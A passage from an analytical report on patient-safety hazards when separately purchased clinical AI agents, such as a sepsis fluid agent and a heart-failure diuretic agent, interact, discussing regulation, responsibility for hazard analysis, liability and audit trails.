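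Each maker relies on a clinician to correct its agent's mistakes, but the hospital has given that clinician's work to the other agent. A safety officer who compared the entries in the two logs would have a good chance of seeing the problem. English rules therefore come closest to requiring someone to notice it when the second agent is installed. But the officer could complete the second log without opening the first, and it would be hard to say that this broke the law, because the duty is only to "have regard to" the standard.

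The potassium case would probably fall outside both sets of rules. The hospital never bought the online renewal program, so it has no reason to list it in a hazard log.

### Who should do the analysis?

The argument for holding makers responsible is that they have the necessary knowledge. Only the heart-failure agent's maker can say how the agent interprets a rise in weight, or change that interpretation. The FDA's closed-loop guidance partly reflects this view. The best objection is that a maker cannot test its product with everything a hospital might own.

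The sepsis agent's maker may not need the other maker's product to find this hazard. For devices meant to connect with a whole class of products, the FDA suggests testing with a representative of the class. The maker could run its agent against a simple simulated program that removes fluid whenever the patient's weight rises. This would reveal the cycle regardless of who made the second agent, but not how severe it would be with a particular product.

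Others put more of the responsibility on hospitals. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, argues that health care institutions need to ask whether a system is "being used safely, here, by these people, for this purpose". Di Palma, Scendoni and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating enterprise risk management to address AI-related risks in healthcare*, propose that hospitals manage clinical, technical and financial risks together instead of department by department. They expect more trouble when AI systems communicate with each other than when they work alone. That is reasonable for errors that spread through data, but a hospital that examined only systems that communicate would miss the sepsis and heart-failure agents.

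The main difficulty with making hospitals responsible for this analysis is that they lack the information to do it. A hospital cannot see inside the products, and an update to one can make an earlier analysis wrong. It could use its purchasing contracts to require each product's list of unsafe commands, its reaction times, and notice of every update. A large hospital group might get these terms, but a small hospital probably would not unless a regulator made disclosure compulsory.

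A third candidate is whoever combines the products. The FDA regards system integrators and designers as responsible for the safe operation of the systems they put together, and a company that sold a supervisor for all fluid orders would fit that description. Often no such company exists, because the hospital bought its agents in different years and nobody designed the combination. The supplier of the health record could analyse the hazards, since both agents' orders pass through its software. But a supplier that also sells agents would have a commercial reason to find fault with its competitors' products.

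Several researchers want regulators to do more. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, review proposals for regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials that let a regulator observe how agents behave together before wider use. They also favour continuous monitoring over a single approval. No regulator could examine every hospital's mix of products, but it can see patterns across hospitals. If the same pair of agents injured one patient in each of ten hospitals, each hospital would have a single puzzling case. A regulator could connect all ten, provided each report named every AI system acting on the patient, not only the suspected one.

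The hospital is best placed to start the analysis because only it can list the products it uses, but it can finish only if makers are required to answer its questions. The English standards already provide much of this structure. They would come close to covering interactions if hospitals had to check a new product's hazards against their existing hazard logs, and if makers had to disclose how their products respond when another program changes the same patient's treatment.

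### Tracing blame after an injury

Suppose the woman with heart failure and pneumonia suffers permanent kidney damage. Each maker can show that its agent followed the relevant guideline. The nurse carried out valid orders, and the doctor received a summary from each agent only every twelve hours. Xie and colleagues call this a "many hands" problem, in which so many people and programs contribute to an outcome that none of them fully controls it.

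Their review covers 21 articles published between 2022 and 2025, eight of them reviews. It is a good guide to what researchers worry about, but it does not show how courts would decide such a case.

Negligence depends partly on whether someone could have foreseen the harm. Xie and colleagues argue that agents may behave in ways that nobody programmed or expected, which makes it difficult to blame the developer or the clinician. This argument is weak for the sepsis and heart-failure agents, because any cardiologist could predict that fluid and diuretics will work against each other. It is stronger when a conversation between language-model agents develops in an unusual way.

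A written hazard analysis would make the harm even easier to foresee. A hospital might therefore decide not to write one, for fear that an analysis it could not fully act on would later be used against it. A clear legal duty to do the analysis would remove much of that temptation, because not having one could also be held against the hospital.

One proposal in the review is to share liability, with vendors responsible for technical accuracy within stated limits and clinicians for the final clinical judgment. This division works for a misread X-ray, but it would put all the blame on the clinicians in the case of the two agents, because both products performed within their limits. The proposal needs a third part to cover harm that neither product would have caused alone.

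Better records would make it easier to find out what happened. Xie and colleagues recommend that an audit trail record the following for each decision:

- the agent's identity and role
- the data or event that prompted the decision
- the agent's output and its level of confidence
- any other agent that used the output
- whether a person overrode the decision

The fourth item would be blank for the sepsis agent's fluid orders, because the heart-failure agent received only data showing the patient's resulting weight gain. Investigators would also need a record of every treatment the patient actually received, timed by a common clock, to match each order to the change that followed.

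A complete record helps only if someone suspects an interaction. The review cites evidence that people who work with confident AI agents tend to credit the system for successes and blame themselves for failures. A nurse might report the woman's injury as their own mistake in managing her fluids, and the hospital might never investigate the two agents.

### What hospitals have done so far

Xie and colleagues describe many proposals for governing groups of agents, but no hospital that has analysed the interactions between two makers' products. Di Palma and colleagues illustrate their approach with a pneumonia detector, a telemedicine platform, a program that prioritizes emergency patients and a system for monitoring people with COVID-19, but they consider each one separately. Hospitals seldom publish their hazard logs, so some may have done such an analysis without reporting it.

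The nearest examples both fall short. The Brussels trial of separate anaesthesia, fluid and ventilation devices was a research project with experts present. The hospital that applied STPA to its new radiotherapy machines studied one treatment pathway rather than a conflict between AI products.

The radiotherapy team's estimate of 200 to 250 hours for one analysis gives a rough idea of the work involved. If a hospital sorted forty AI products into ten groups of four by what they control, such as fluid balance or bed allocation, analysing each group once would take 2,000 to 2,500 hours, a little more than one person's working year. A separate FMEA of every pair would take almost 75,000 hours.

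A large hospital could manage that, but a small one might have to share the work with others that use the same products. Xie and colleagues also point to the continuing costs of training staff, connecting agents to the health record and monitoring them, which many health systems already struggle to meet. The estimate also leaves out interactions between groups, even though alerts from all ten could compete for the same nurse's time.
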